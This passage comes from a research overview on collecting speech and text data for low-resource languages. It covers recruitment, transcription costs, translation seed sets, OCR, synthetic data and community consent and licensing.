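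Diarra, Kamaté and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a collection from noisy speech in *Kunnafonidilaw ka Cadeau*. Unlike most of the Nigerian stations that Odoje approached, four broadcasters in Mali gave them recordings, about 300 hours in Bambara. The programmes include music, phone-in callers, overlapping speech and a lot of French. The team trained a recogniser on 33 hours of this speech and compared it with a version of the same model trained on 98 hours of cleaner recordings. Human judges preferred the one trained on radio, even though its word error rate on the test clips was higher (39.4% compared with 36.1%). The result is weak evidence because the test contained only 45 clips, totalling three minutes, and a third came from the same radio collection. But it suggests that a project can be too strict about excluding noise and French words if its callers will produce both.

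### Who ends up in the recordings

Both projects set targets for age and sex, and both missed their age targets by a wide margin.

| | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 158,441 | 4,677 |
| Women | 53% | 41% (sex unknown for 11%) |
| Age target | Even spread from 20 to 70 | At least 15% in each of five age groups |
| Youngest group | 61% aged 20 to 30 | 39% aged 18 to 29 |
| Older speakers | 11% over 50 | 5% over 40 |
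| Education | 34% graduates, 38% finished twelfth grade | 64% tertiary, 20% secondary, 3% primary |

The Kenyan figures somewhat understate the share of older people, because the project had no age for about 40% of contributors. Among those with a recorded age, about 9% were over 40, while the target implied at least 45%. Students and unemployed people made up more than half of all contributors. They probably had more free time to record, and the students were likely to be comfortable using an app.

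In India, picture prompts let people take part without reading, but at least 87% of speakers had still finished tenth grade. A coordinator who must find 800 people can fill the list fastest with young adults who are at home, own a phone and understand the task at once. CLEAR Global's *6.1 Identifying contributor profiles* lists basic digital skills among the qualities to look for in contributors. Selecting for those skills makes a project easier to run but excludes some of the people whose speech is hardest to find.

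The imbalance affects tests as well as training. Test recordings usually come from the same collection, so if most of its speakers are young and educated, most of the test speakers will be too. A low error rate on that test is weak evidence that the recogniser will work for an older woman who has never left her village. Projects could reserve places in the test for older speakers and people with little schooling, even if they cannot find enough of them to balance the whole collection. They could also pay coordinators more for recruits from groups that are hard to reach.

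### Deciding which recordings to keep

The Indian project used software to check recordings before anyone listened to them. The software checked for missing consent forms, duplicate files, long silences and speakers with more than 15 minutes of audio. It also flagged impossible details, such as a speaker who had supposedly lived in a place for longer than they had been alive. People from the same district then listened to a sample that included at least one clip from every speaker. They answered questions such as whether only one person was speaking, whether the clip was about the picture and whether the speaker sounded like someone from their district.

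Payment to the companies depended on the results. If less than 3% of the audio in a batch broke the rules, the project accepted and paid for all of it. Between 3% and 10%, the company had to replace the faulty audio with new recordings from similar speakers in the same place. Above 10%, the project rejected the whole batch. This gave the companies a strong reason to catch mistakes in the field, where re-recording is cheapest. The speakers' ages suggest that the project enforced its rules on sound more strictly than its rules on who should speak.

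In Kenya, validators rejected 1.5% to 5% of scripted recordings, depending on the language, and 6% to 17% of spontaneous ones. They gave general poor quality as the reason for 51% of rejections, background noise for 30.5%, long pauses or slow speech for 9.4%, and unclear or quiet voices for 9%. "General poor quality" is too vague to help anyone make a better recording, and the team recommends standard reasons for rejection.

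Some of the rejected clips may have been good speech. People pause, hesitate and break off when they talk freely, and older people may do so more often. If validators discard clips because the speaker is slow or quiet, they could reduce the share of older speakers in a collection that already skews young.

Smaller projects can train their own contributors as checkers. In CLEAR Global's pilot, anyone who had recorded at least an hour of speech with an approval rate of 80% or more could rate other people's recordings. Ratings from the Language Leads counted for more. This gives good contributors a new role and reduces the need to hire staff, but it depends on the first approvals being sound.

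### Why transcription is the bottleneck

Transcribers of spontaneous speech have to write down every word, including repetitions, false starts and grammatical mistakes. The Indian project required them to write spoken numbers in words and to use a special mark for inaudible or unintelligible speech. It discarded any clip in which these marks replaced more than a quarter of the words. Kenyan transcribers also tagged every word from another language. Each rule makes the transcripts more consistent but slows the work.

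Diarra and colleagues measured how long it takes to correct machine-made transcripts of Bambara speech. Seven people spent about 1,260 hours correcting a recogniser's drafts for 39.3 hours of audio, or 32 hours of work for each hour of speech. An earlier project using the same recogniser needed 36 hours for each hour of speech. The team thinks its people were faster because they could write numbers as digits and did not have to follow a single standard spelling. But the variation in numbers, tags and French words made the transcripts harder for models to learn from, and word error rates rarely fell below 70% until the team used a program to standardise the transcripts.

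Even careful transcribers disagree about what was said in a recording. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes the picture-based speech collection in 19 African languages that Olufemi and colleagues used for their tests. When two people transcribed the same clip, their versions differed in 4.8% of characters on average. If character and word errors are related as they were in Olufemi and colleagues' results, the two versions would differ in roughly 12% to 28% of words, enough to account for part of a recogniser's measured error rate.

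Because transcription takes so long, most large collections contain much more audio than transcribed text. The Indian project transcribed 2,043 of its 31,255 hours, or 6.5%, and Diack and colleagues report about 2,340 transcribed hours out of 14,140, or 17%. The untranscribed audio in both collections can still be used for pretraining. The Kenyan team transcribed a much larger share of its spontaneous speech, from 60% in Dholuo to all of it in Maasai and Somali.

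The Puno Quechua project shows how hard this step is for volunteers. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* reports on a recording campaign in January and February 2026. Of the 396 people who registered, 151 contributed and 31 completed all the tasks. The collection now has 34.8 hours of scripted speech, of which volunteers have validated 30.5. It also has 35.3 hours of spontaneous speech, but only 5.18 hours have a validated transcript. Volunteers check a scripted clip by comparing it with a sentence on the screen. Transcribing a spontaneous clip requires someone who can write Quechua, and schools in Puno teach almost entirely in Spanish. At the Bambara rate, transcribing the remaining 30 hours would take about 960 hours of work, or six months for one person working full-time.

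The Quechua team used Meta's largest Omnilingual model to transcribe the remaining recordings automatically. When the team added these transcripts to the training data, its best model's word error rate on spontaneous speech fell from 13.6% to 3.15%, although the test used only 16 minutes of audio. On radio and social media recordings, the rate fell from 35.0% to 27.4%. The Meta model that produced the transcripts was still more accurate on those recordings, with an error rate of 23.7%, but the team's model uses about a fifteenth as much memory, so it may be the better choice for a local service.

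This shortcut works only where a good recogniser already exists. In *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026), researchers used recognisers to transcribe YouTube videos in two West African languages, and people rated 50 transcripts in each. The Hausa transcripts averaged 57.4 out of 100, and the Fongbe transcripts only 36.5. The Fongbe recogniser was trained on 12 hours of speech and had a word error rate of 9.48% on recordings like those in its training data, but this low error rate did not mean its transcripts of other speech were reliable.

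### A budget for 50 hours

The Kenyan rates make it possible to estimate the cost of a small collection. Speakers earned Ksh 2,000 (about $15) for each hour of recordings that passed the checks. Transcribers earned Ksh 5,000 "per hour" and reviewers of transcripts Ksh 3,500 "per hour of review". The paper does not specify whether the last two rates are for hours of audio or hours of work, which makes a large difference to the budget.

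The table gives three estimates for 50 hours of spontaneous speech. Where an estimate counts hours of work, it assumes that each hour of audio takes 32 hours to transcribe, as in Mali, and two hours to review, which is a guess. The dollar amounts use the project's exchange rate of Ksh 130 to the dollar.

| Cost in Ksh | Both rates per hour of audio | Transcription per hour of audio, review per hour of work | Both rates per hour of work |
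|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Transcription | 250,000 | 250,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Review | 175,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Total | 525,000 | 700,000 | 8,450,000 |
| Total in dollars | $4,040 | $5,380 | $65,000 |

The $65,000 estimate is probably too high, because it would mean paying a transcriber as much for an hour's work as the project allowed for a night's accommodation. Kenyan contributors also spoke one at a time in quiet places, so their recordings should be quicker to transcribe than Malian radio. But if the rate was for an hour of audio, a transcriber working at the Malian pace would have earned only about Ksh 156 an hour, which matters for judging whether the pay was fair. Projects should therefore time two or three people transcribing an hour of local recordings before setting a budget.

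Fieldwork adds to the total. At the Kenyan rates, a project recording an hour from each of 50 speakers can expect to pay Ksh 35,000 to the coordinator who recruits them, Ksh 15,000 for 1,000 picture prompts and about Ksh 10,000 to people who check the recordings. Five days in the field might cost another Ksh 70,000 for a hired venue, accommodation, meals, phone credit and refreshments. These items come to Ksh 130,000, or $1,000, excluding transport, salaries, software, and phones for people who don't have a suitable one. Recording the same 50 hours from 200 speakers, as the Indian limit of 15 minutes each would require, would raise the cost of recruitment and refreshments.

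Scripted speech needs no transcription, but it doesn't always cost less than spontaneous speech. The Kenyan project paid Ksh 10 for each sentence that someone translated or wrote. A validated hour takes 800 to 1,000 sentences, so the text costs Ksh 8,000 to 10,000. Adding the speaker's Ksh 2,000 brings the total to between Ksh 10,000 and 12,000, about the same as the lowest estimate for an hour of spontaneous speech (Ksh 10,500). Having three people read each sentence would reduce the cost to about Ksh 5,000 per hour, but the collection would contain only a third as many different sentences. Free text from an archive, if any exists in the language, would reduce the cost further.

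### What volunteers and a radio station can do

Communities with no budget can use Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences aloud and other volunteers vote on the recordings. Two votes in favour validate a clip, and two against reject it. To open a collection for a low-resource language, volunteers must translate about 300 pieces of the website's text and supply 750 public-domain sentences, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice localisation overhaul*.

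Collecting speech can start slowly, even for Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan with more than 60 million speakers. *Pashto Common Voice* (Rahman and Rehman, 2026) describes how volunteers translated the Common Voice website, gathered sentences and ran a Facebook page. They extracted about 27,000 sentences from the Pashto Wikipedia, but only about 5,000 passed review by other volunteers. People writing online often leave out Pashto letters that are missing from standard Arabic and Persian keyboards, so the project also needed sentences written specially to cover the sounds of those letters. After more than a year, the collection had 2.1 hours of speech from nine people.

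An organiser then arranged interviews with two journalists at the Pashto service of Voice of America, the US international broadcaster. Three months later, the collection had 971 speakers and 75.9 hours of speech. The broadcasts are the most likely cause of the increase, since no other change to the site explains it, but nobody ran a controlled test. The volunteers had already made tutorial videos and built an online following, so people who heard about the project could learn how to take part.

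The effect of the first broadcast faded. By September 2025 the collection had 147 hours from 1,483 people, but only 20 of them had joined in the previous three months. Checking had also fallen behind, and 39% of clips still needed more votes. Rahman and Rehman estimate that reviewing them would add 57 validated hours, more than most low-resource languages have in total. A second broadcast might therefore do more good if it asked people to check recordings rather than make new ones.

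Relying on volunteers also determined who was recorded. Most speakers came from the Pashto diaspora, the northern dialect group was probably overrepresented, and 98% of speakers did not give their sex. A local radio station might reach rural listeners better than an international broadcaster, but those listeners would still need a phone and a connection. They would also need to be able to read, because all the recordings are of people reading aloud. A model trained on the collection had a word error rate of 13.4% on similar recordings. This can't be compared with the untrained model's 99.0%, which came from a different test, and it doesn't show how well the new model would handle conversation.

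### Releasing the recordings and training models

Before releasing a collection, a project removes names and other personal details, describes who the speakers were, and chooses a licence that its contributors have agreed to. It should also put all of a speaker's clips in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise a model can score well by having learned a familiar voice. The Kenyan team divided its speakers this way and keeps 5% of the data hidden so that developers can't train on the test data. allAfrica's *Plus de 210 heures de données vocales collectées en trois langues nationales* (2026) reports that partners in Senegal released more than 210 hours of speech in Wolof, Pulaar and Serer in October 2026, along with models and evaluation tools.

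The Indian team tested its collection by fine-tuning three speech recognisers on six languages, with training data ranging from 594 hours of Hindi to 24 hours of Bhojpuri. Before fine-tuning, existing models often wrote the smaller languages in the wrong script or repeated themselves. Fine-tuning improved results substantially in both large and small languages. The Hindi tests included seven sets of recordings from other projects, some of which team members had worked on. Bhojpuri and Chakma had no other public test set, so nobody knows how well the fine-tuned models handle speech in those languages when it is recorded differently.

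In another experiment, the team trained nine copies of a small Whisper model, each on Hindi from a single state, and tested every copy on recordings from all nine states. The copies tended to do better in states close to their own than in distant ones. Easier recordings in some states cannot fully explain this, because which states are close depends on where the copy's training speech came from. The amount of training speech ranged from 130 hours in Bihar to 4.5 in Andhra Pradesh, so the experiment cannot show how many local hours a recogniser needs. The team also did not test starting with a model trained on all the available Hindi and adding a few hours from the district where callers live, which is what a local service would most likely do.

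## Producing text through translation, digitisation and machine generation

Transcribing speech produces some text in a rural language, but at the pace in Mali, each hour of speech takes 32 hours of work. Projects can get more text by asking speakers to translate sentences or write their own, by scanning books and manuscripts, or by generating sentences with a model. The choice affects who can take part and how closely the text resembles what speakers would write on their own.

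### Choosing sentences to translate

A project can spend its translation budget only once, so it needs good sentences before anyone starts translating. Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *SMOL*, describe how Google chose them for a collection in 115 languages. For one part of it, they wanted a small set of English sentences that together contained thousands of common English words. A program gave every candidate sentence a score,

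$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{|W_s \cap T|}{|W_s|}$$

where *W<sub>s</sub>* is the set of words in the sentence and *T* is the set of listed words that no chosen sentence contains yet. The score is the share of the sentence's words that are still on the list. The program picked the highest-scoring sentence, removed its words from *T* and scored the rest again.

In a trial on nine languages, a model fine-tuned on sentences chosen this way had a chrF score of 31.7, compared with 30.5 for one fine-tuned on randomly chosen sentences. chrF measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short runs of letters a machine translation shares with a human one. On a full web crawl, the method worked badly by itself because nonsense strings packed with listed words got the top scores. A researcher had to pick sensible sentences from each batch and edit them. Professionals translated the resulting 863 sentences,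 which covered 5,519 words, into 81 languages. For the other part of the collection, a language model wrote 584 short English documents. Professionals translated between 66 and 584 of them into each of 100 languages, with more for languages with more speakers.

Google's team checked the translations for duplicates, odd lengths and similarity to Google Translate's output, because it had told translators not to use that tool. It found and fixed wrong characters from old fonts, especially in West African languages. It did not check fluency, because some of the languages had no trusted speakers outside the translation agency and no model that could measure it.

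Meta built a similar set, NLLB-Seed, described in *No Language Left Behind* (2022). Professionals translated about 6,000 sentences from English Wikipedia into 39 languages. The sentences came from articles on a list of topics that every Wikipedia edition should cover. The Lombard corpus in which a speaker found 99 of 100 entries usable is a later version of this set. But encyclopedia sentences are hard to translate. *Omnilingual MT* classes 54% of the texts in NLLB-Seed as difficult, possibly because of technical terms, compared with about 10% in MeDLEy, Meta's newer set.

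### What a translation carries over from its source

Translators who work from a list of common English words may never need their own language's words for soils, kin or the stages of a millet crop. Such a list includes "uncle", for example, but has no separate entry for a mother's brother. Translators also tend to follow the grammar of the source. *Omnilingual MT* gives the example of "I'm leaving tomorrow", which uses a verb form that Spanish does not use for future events. A Spanish editor would catch a translation that copied this form, but a small language may have no editor.

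Starting from English also limits who can translate. When Meta commissioned a test set in 275 languages, agencies that worked only from English delivered worse translations at higher cost. It was easier to find translators who could work from French, Indonesian, Swahili or Spanish. For MeDLEy, linguists therefore wrote 605 paragraphs in five large languages, which translators put into eight widely spoken languages. Those translating into the 109 low-resource languages then worked from whichever of the eight suited them. The paragraphs cover 61 grammatical functions, such as showing respect or saying where something is, so that the translations use as much of each language's grammar as possible. However, nobody wrote an original paragraph in any of the 109 languages, so the topics still come from elsewhere.

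A simpler way to cover local topics is to translate local newspapers. For *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!*, Adelani, Alabi and colleagues (2022) took English and French articles from news sites in countries such as Mali, Uganda and Ghana. Professional translators took one to four months to translate 5,000 to 8,000 sentences per language.

### Translating first or speaking first

*The Thiomi Dataset* (Mutisya, Mugane and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone-based platform that collects both translations and original speech in ten African languages. In the text-first route, contributors translate from a pool of 100,000 English sentences about subjects such as health, farming and school. Other contributors check the translations and read them aloud. In the audio-first route, people speak freely in their own language, others transcribe the recordings, and someone may then translate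 the transcripts into English. This route avoids English topics and phrasing and is open to people who do not write. Mutisya and colleagues consider it particularly valuable for Maasai, Kipsigis and Fulani, which have less settled spelling.

Their counts suggest that it has not yet produced anything for those three languages.

| Language | Sentences translated | Approved by other contributors | Passed expert review | Recordings |
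|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali | 103,086 | 100% | 99.7% | 97,537 |
| Kikuyu | 103,669 | 98.7% | 87.7% | 71,334 |
| Kamba | 103,554 | 86.4% | 75.2% | 54,469 |
| Fulani | 70,143 | 92.1% | 79.3% | 0 |
| Maasai | 27,786 | 75.6% | not given | 0 |
| Kipsigis | 21,024 | 14.3% | not given | 0 |

The paper nevertheless reports speech recognition word error rates of 11% to 14% for Fulani, Maasai and Kipsigis. It gives no source for the recordings, so these results are best ignored until it does.

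The table also shows the limits of checking by fellow contributors. Experts reviewed a random 10% of the approved sentences, and about a quarter of the Kamba sentences they reviewed failed. If the sample was representative, roughly 20,000 of the approved Kamba sentences that no expert reviewed would also fail. Checking had only recently begun in Kipsigis, so the low approval rate there is less worrying than it looks.

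### Script, spelling and dialect in Tamazight

Tamazight, also known as Berber, has more than 40 million speakers, mainly in Morocco and Algeria. People write it in the Latin, Arabic and Tifinagh alphabets. Morocco made a modern form of Tifinagh the official script in 2003, and a royal institute created a standard language from the main Moroccan dialects. Many people who learned Tamazight at home know neither the script nor the standard.

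*Awal* (Öktem and Boudichat, 2025) describes a website of the same name that three organisations in Catalonia launched in 2024. Volunteers translate sentences into or out of Tamazight, using Tifinagh or Latin letters, and check one another's work. After almost 18 months, 286 people had registered and 66 had contributed a translation. The site had 6,421 translations, of which 2,182 had received the two required approvals. More than half of all translations apparently came from one weekend event in February 2024, which collected over 3,500 sentences.

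People at workshops often said that they "don't write correctly" and left the task to others. Some of them wrote Tamazight in Latin letters to their families every day, but thought this was not good enough for a public collection. The site accepts all dialects and does not require the official standard, but the existence of that standard was enough to put them off. Most of the text came from linguists, researchers and activists.

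Contributors also differed in the script they used. About 69% of translations from or into English were in Tifinagh, while 81% of those paired with Catalan and 93% with Spanish were in Latin letters. Training a model on only one script would therefore exclude most of the material from some groups of contributors.

Dialect labels caused a separate dispute. Contributors could mark their text as Standard Moroccan, Central, Tarifit, Tachelhit or "Other", which left no label for Kabyle, a major variety in Algeria, except "Other". Academics advised against any labels because they consider the written language unified, but many speakers abroad found the standard unfamiliar. Without labels, a developer cannot tell whether a model is failing on one dialect. The organisers also worried about words borrowed from Moroccan Arabic, although a farmer asking for advice would probably use them.

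Öktem and Boudichat propose concentrating on academics and activists, who supply the most sentences. That would probably enlarge the corpus fastest, but would make its text less like what most speakers write. They also want the site to accept audio, which would let people contribute without first deciding how to spell.

### Scanning books and manuscripts

Character recognition software turns the image of a page into text. In *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR*, Wright, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested it on Lakota, a North American language with about 2,000 speakers, most of them elders. The researchers transcribed 44 pages by hand. Most came from typed manuscripts from the 1930s by the Lakota linguist Ella Deloria, with accent marks added in ink or pencil, and the rest came from cleaner teaching materials. All the sources mix Lakota and English.

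| Software | Character error rate, lines marked by hand | Character error rate, lines found automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract, untrained | 32.6% | not tested |
| Transkribus, untrained | 15.7% | not tested |
| GLM-OCR, untrained | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| GLM-OCR, trained on about 35 pages | 4.4% | 7.0% |
| The same model, trained to correct a first draft | 3.9% | 7.0% |

Much of the improvement came from the accent marks, which the untrained models usually left out. The correcting model's error rate fell below 10% with four pages of training data and to about 5% with nine. Finding the lines on each page was harder because the automatic tool sometimes cut off accents or missed handwritten notes.

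These error rates allow a rough estimate of how long correction would take. The 44 pages average about 1,030 characters each. With automatic line-finding, the untrained model would leave about 205 errors on a page, and the trained one about 72. If finding and fixing an error took ten seconds, which is a guess, correcting all 1,137 pages that the team scanned would take about 650 hours with the first model and 230 with the second. The time saved may be smaller because someone still has to read every line, and Wright and colleagues warn that fewer errors do not automatically mean less proofreading.

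Unsettled spelling also complicates this method. Writers have used more than ten spelling systems for Lakota, and the tests covered two. A model trained on both did about as well on the Lakota text as separate models for each, at least when it read the page directly rather than correcting a draft. The combined text still spells the same words in two ways, and someone must reconcile these spellings before it can serve as one corpus.

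Software that corrects an OCR program's errors may also need retraining if a project switches to a different OCR program. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) trained a corrector on 6,000 examples of one program's mistakes in Hindi. The corrector improved that program's output, but it either had no effect on the output of three others or made it worse.

Dictionaries are a good place to start scanning, since about 75% of languages have one, according to an estimate in Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), *AFRILANGTUTOR*. They gathered 194,792 entries in ten African languages from scanned dictionaries and websites. Native speakers corrected the text-recognition errors and checked the English meanings.

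### How many translated sentences a model needs

Adelani and colleagues gave the first broad answer by fine-tuning M2M-100, a translation model that Meta had trained on 100 languages, on their news sentences. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from English or French into seven of the languages. BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many words and phrases match a human translation.

| Language | News sentences in training | BLEU before | BLEU after |
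|---|---|---|---|
| Setswana | 2,100 | 1.1 | 24.7 |
| Mossi | 2,287 | not covered | 1.0 |
| Hausa | 3,098 | 0.4 | 16.0 |
| Bambara | 3,302 | not covered | 22.7 |
| Wolof | 3,360 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Yoruba | 6,644 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| Swahili | 30,782 | 20.1 | 26.7 |

A few thousand sentences turned a useless translation system into a rough but usable one for Setswana and Bambara, but barely improved the one for Mossi. The number of sentences alone is therefore a poor guide to translation quality. BLEU also penalises languages with long words, so scores in different rows are only loosely comparable.

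The topic of the training sentences mattered more than their number. In three languages, 2,500 news sentences were enough for M2M-100 to beat a model trained from scratch on the news data plus a much larger amount of religious text. Part of that advantage came from M2M-100's earlier training, but mixing religious text into M2M-100's own training data helped on average only if the model had a final round of training on news alone. A version trained only on religious text translated a Luganda sentence about the world's first novel as one about a "scroll", and turned the three pillars of a political transition in Mali into three grasshoppers.

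By this standard, Awal's 2,182 approved translations would in total be nearly enough for a first system. But they are divided among six other languages, two scripts and several dialects, so any one combination has far fewer.

In newer results, the gain from added data depends on how well a model already covers the language. *Omnilingual MT* reports tests in Bambara, Mossi, Wolof, Yoruba and Luganda using MeDLEy and both parts of SMOL, which together equal roughly 6,000 sentences per language. For translation out of English, adding this data raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, from 8.5 to 28.1 on a version of chrF, and Llama was still improving when the last batch was added. The score of NLLB-200, a translation model that already covered these languages, rose only from 31.8 to 34.7.

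Caswell and colleagues found a similar gain of about four points, from 36.9 to 41.0, when they fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash on SMOL and a list of translated words in 73 languages. Without fine-tuning, adding ten relevant translations to the prompt for each new sentence raised the model's score to 39.3. A project with a few hundred good translations can therefore improve a commercial model's output somewhat without training it. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now several generations old, and current models may start higher and gain less.

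Much larger collections still bring better results. Across some 1,600 languages, the quality of Meta's translations rose noticeably at about 40,000 translated passages (roughly a Bible plus one other source) and again at about a million. Some languages with fewer than 1,000 passages did just as well, probably because they closely resemble a large language. A Kikuyu system trained on 65,482 sentence pairs from Thiomi reached a BLEU score of 43.8 into English and 30.7 out of it. These scores probably overstate how well the system translates other kinds of text, since the test sentences were similar to the training ones.

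### Back-translation

Back-translation produces sentence pairs from text that nobody has translated. Suppose a developer has a Bambara news report and wants a system that translates English into Bambara. An existing system translates each Bambara sentence into English, and the developer trains the new model with the machine's English as the input and the reporter's Bambara as the output. The new model learns to write Bambara from sentences that a person wrote, and the machine's mistakes are mostly in the English input.

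*Omnilingual MT* describes the process on a large scale:

1. A program splits web pages and PDF files into sentences.
2. Language identification software discards uncertain sentences, with a lower cut-off for small languages.
3. A translation model supplies the missing half of each pair.
4. Another model converts both halves into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a program discards pairs whose numbers are too far apart.
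5. Further checks remove endless repetition and "translations" that just copy the original.

For about 1,300 languages with very little translated text, these steps cut some 40 million sentences to 20 million.

The team then varied the share of synthetic pairs while keeping the total amount of training constant. For translation from these languages into English, the score rose from 38.2 with no synthetic pairs to 41.1 with 20%, then fell to 39.9 at 75%. From English into these languages, it rose from 20.0 to 21.3 at 10% and then stayed about level. High-resource languages kept improving up to 75%. Synthetic pairs are a useful supplement for small languages, but they work best when most of the training text is still human-written.

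Back-translation also depends on human work. It needs sentences written by people in the small language, which an unwritten language doesn't have, and a first system that can translate them into English. Seed sets such as MeDLEy are well suited to building that first system. If sentences taken from the web are unlabelled machine translations, the model learns from another system's mistakes.

### Synthetic and human text at equal size

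*Mitigating Data Scarcity for Low-Resource Discourse Classification* (Mahmood, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares equal amounts of synthetic and human-written Urdu data, a comparison missing from the back-translation experiments. The task was to decide which of 13 relations holds between two statements. For example, "the pipe burst" is the cause of "the street was flooded". Four language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote Urdu examples of each relation, guided by three English examples from the *Wall Street Journal*. The human-written examples came from Urdu newspapers and Wikipedia.

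The researchers trained five small models on about 6,400 examples of each kind and tested them on 2,763 examples of real Urdu. Always choosing the most common relation would score 28.8%.

| Model trained | Human Urdu | Synthetic Urdu, same size | Synthetic Urdu, 69,395 examples | Human English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 68.2% | 42.0% | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| mDeBERTa-v3 | 67.2% | 39.2% | 41.9% | 36.6% |
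| mBERT | 64.1% | 37.7% | 39.7% | 35.9% |
| Glot500 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 41.7% | 34.6% |
| MuRIL | 41.3% | 32.6% | 39.4% | 25.6% |

In four of the five models, human text scored 24 to 28 points higher than synthetic text, and using nearly eleven times as much synthetic text narrowed the gap by only two or three points. Synthetic Urdu usually worked better than transfer from English, so it was useful when no human text was available. It also scored slightly higher than human text on three of the relations, though both scored low on those.

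However, the human examples had the added advantage of coming from the same sources as the test and going through the same labelling process, in which annotators reviewed only examples on which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had already agreed. The gap might be smaller on Urdu conversation. The models that wrote the synthetic examples are also old now.

Other studies found smaller gaps between synthetic and real training data. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) tested three tasks in 11 languages and found a gap as small as 5% in some settings. The best methods gave the generating model human-written examples in the target language, then had a model revise the output. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), the gap was at most 2% with Gemma or Qwen models, but larger in the main experiments. All these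 studies trained models to label text. A label can be right even if the sentence is awkward, so the results do little to show whether synthetic text can teach a model to write well.

### Whether strong models can replace human writers

The best model now does almost as well in Yoruba as in English on a translated exam, so a developer might reasonably ask it to write the missing text. This already works to some extent for languages with a fair amount of data. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), reviewers rated machine-written sentences in ten African languages on a seven-point scale. In eight of the languages, at least one model averaged more than 5 for readability and naturalness. The best model varied by language, and the researchers could not predict which it would be.

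The method failed where text was scarcest. In a test on very low-resource text, reviewers gave GPT-4o's sentences an average readability score of 1.55. After the researchers fine-tuned the model, using an automatic translation score in Hausa to choose the settings, the average fell to 1.18. Newer models would probably do better, but they have the same shortage of text to learn from. Even Meta's 2026 translation system, built for this purpose, understands only a little over 400 languages "sufficiently well", and generating text in a language is harder than understanding it.

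Machine-written text can also be too uniform. Mahmood and colleagues compared about 18,000 real English examples with a similar number from each generator. The real examples contained 43,101 different words, compared with 33,846 in DeepSeek-R1's and only 8,731 in Llama 3.3's. If vocabulary shrinks this much in English, a model trained on few words of a rural language is unlikely to supply the words missing from its training data.

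Automatic tests can miss such problems. When Mahmood and colleagues trained mBERT on English examples generated by Llama 3.3, it scored over 90% on further examples from Llama but 15.3% on real text, because it had learned patterns in Llama's output instead of the task. A developer without a human-written test set would have seen only the higher score.

Evaluation by another language model is not conclusive either. Belay and colleagues used their dictionaries to generate 78,900 language lessons and exercises with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then trained two smaller models on them. GPT-5.2 rated the trained models 1.8% to 15.5% better, but its own command of Oromo or Lingala also needs checking. The team therefore also had native speakers rate 100 generated samples in each language, and they found the quality acceptable.

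Only a speaker of the language can tell whether a fluent-looking sentence is natural, comes from a neighbouring language or means nothing. Speakers' time is therefore best spent writing test sentences, supplying words and rejecting bad output, which a model cannot do. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), people provide a vocabulary and a few example sentences, and the model composes new text from them. A farmers' group could supply its own names for soils, pests and tools, but its members would still have to check the text the model produced.

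## Consent, pay and ownership of community data

Speakers who record, translate and check data give a project their time and often their voices. In return, they may get a small payment, a share of later sales or control over who uses the result. Projects need to settle these terms before publishing anything, because a community can hardly take back data once it is public.

### Who can refuse, change or stop a use

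A community can take part in a data project to four degrees: it can supply data, be consulted, share decisions or own the result. The degree depends on who can refuse a use of the data, change the terms of that use or stop it later.

Most participants in *VAANI*, the Indian speech project, supply data. Each person can decline, but because the project releases its recordings openly, speakers cannot set terms for developers who download the recordings or stop them from using them.

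Consultation lets people advise on decisions that others make. *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) describes consultations on the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which African legal researchers drafted for African datasets. The licence gives better terms to developing countries than to rich ones. People at Lelapa AI, a South African company, wanted it to favour Africa over everywhere else, but the drafters kept the distinction between developing and rich countries. Lelapa then developed its own licence, Esethu. A village that disagrees with a project's plans is unlikely to have lawyers who could draft an alternative.

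DhoNam, a collection of speech in the Kenyan language Dholuo, is an example of shared decision-making. People who had helped create it attended workshops, worked out how to share the data and chose the NOODL licence. This meant they could change the terms before release. After release, they rely on whoever manages the licence for them to stop a particular user.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, owns the speech models it improves with community recordings. Its language technology grew out of a 2013 meeting, described in the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, where elders resolved to nurture the Māori language of the region and use new technology to keep it alive. Under its *Kaitiakitanga License*, the broadcaster becomes the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of recordings that people share through its Rongo app. It can use them to improve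 its models and decide what others may do with them.

Te Hiku, an organisation, owns the data, so a speaker who gives it a recording also gives it most of the say over later uses. Her influence then depends on how accountable Te Hiku is to her community. Control also depends on who stores the files. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a new storage network for Māori organisations that is independent of government sites.

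### Consent to uses that nobody can foresee

A written consent form is of little use to someone who cannot read. For *Recognizing Every Voice* (2025), a project on speech recognition for rural Bhojpuri-speaking women, researchers worked with ASHA workers and nurse-midwives whom the women already trusted. In awareness sessions, they explained the research, the pay and how they would protect the recordings. In *IndicVoices* (2024), another Indian speech collection, coordinators explain the purpose, time required and pay in person, and people who speak a language but do not read it get no reading tasks.

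People are more likely to believe an explanation from a go-between they trust, but they can also find it harder to refuse that person's request. A woman who depends on a health worker during pregnancy may agree to be recorded to please the worker. Projects can reduce this pressure by having someone else ask for the decision. They can also ask each woman to say in her own words what will happen to her recordings, which shows whether she has understood and gives the project a spoken record of her consent.

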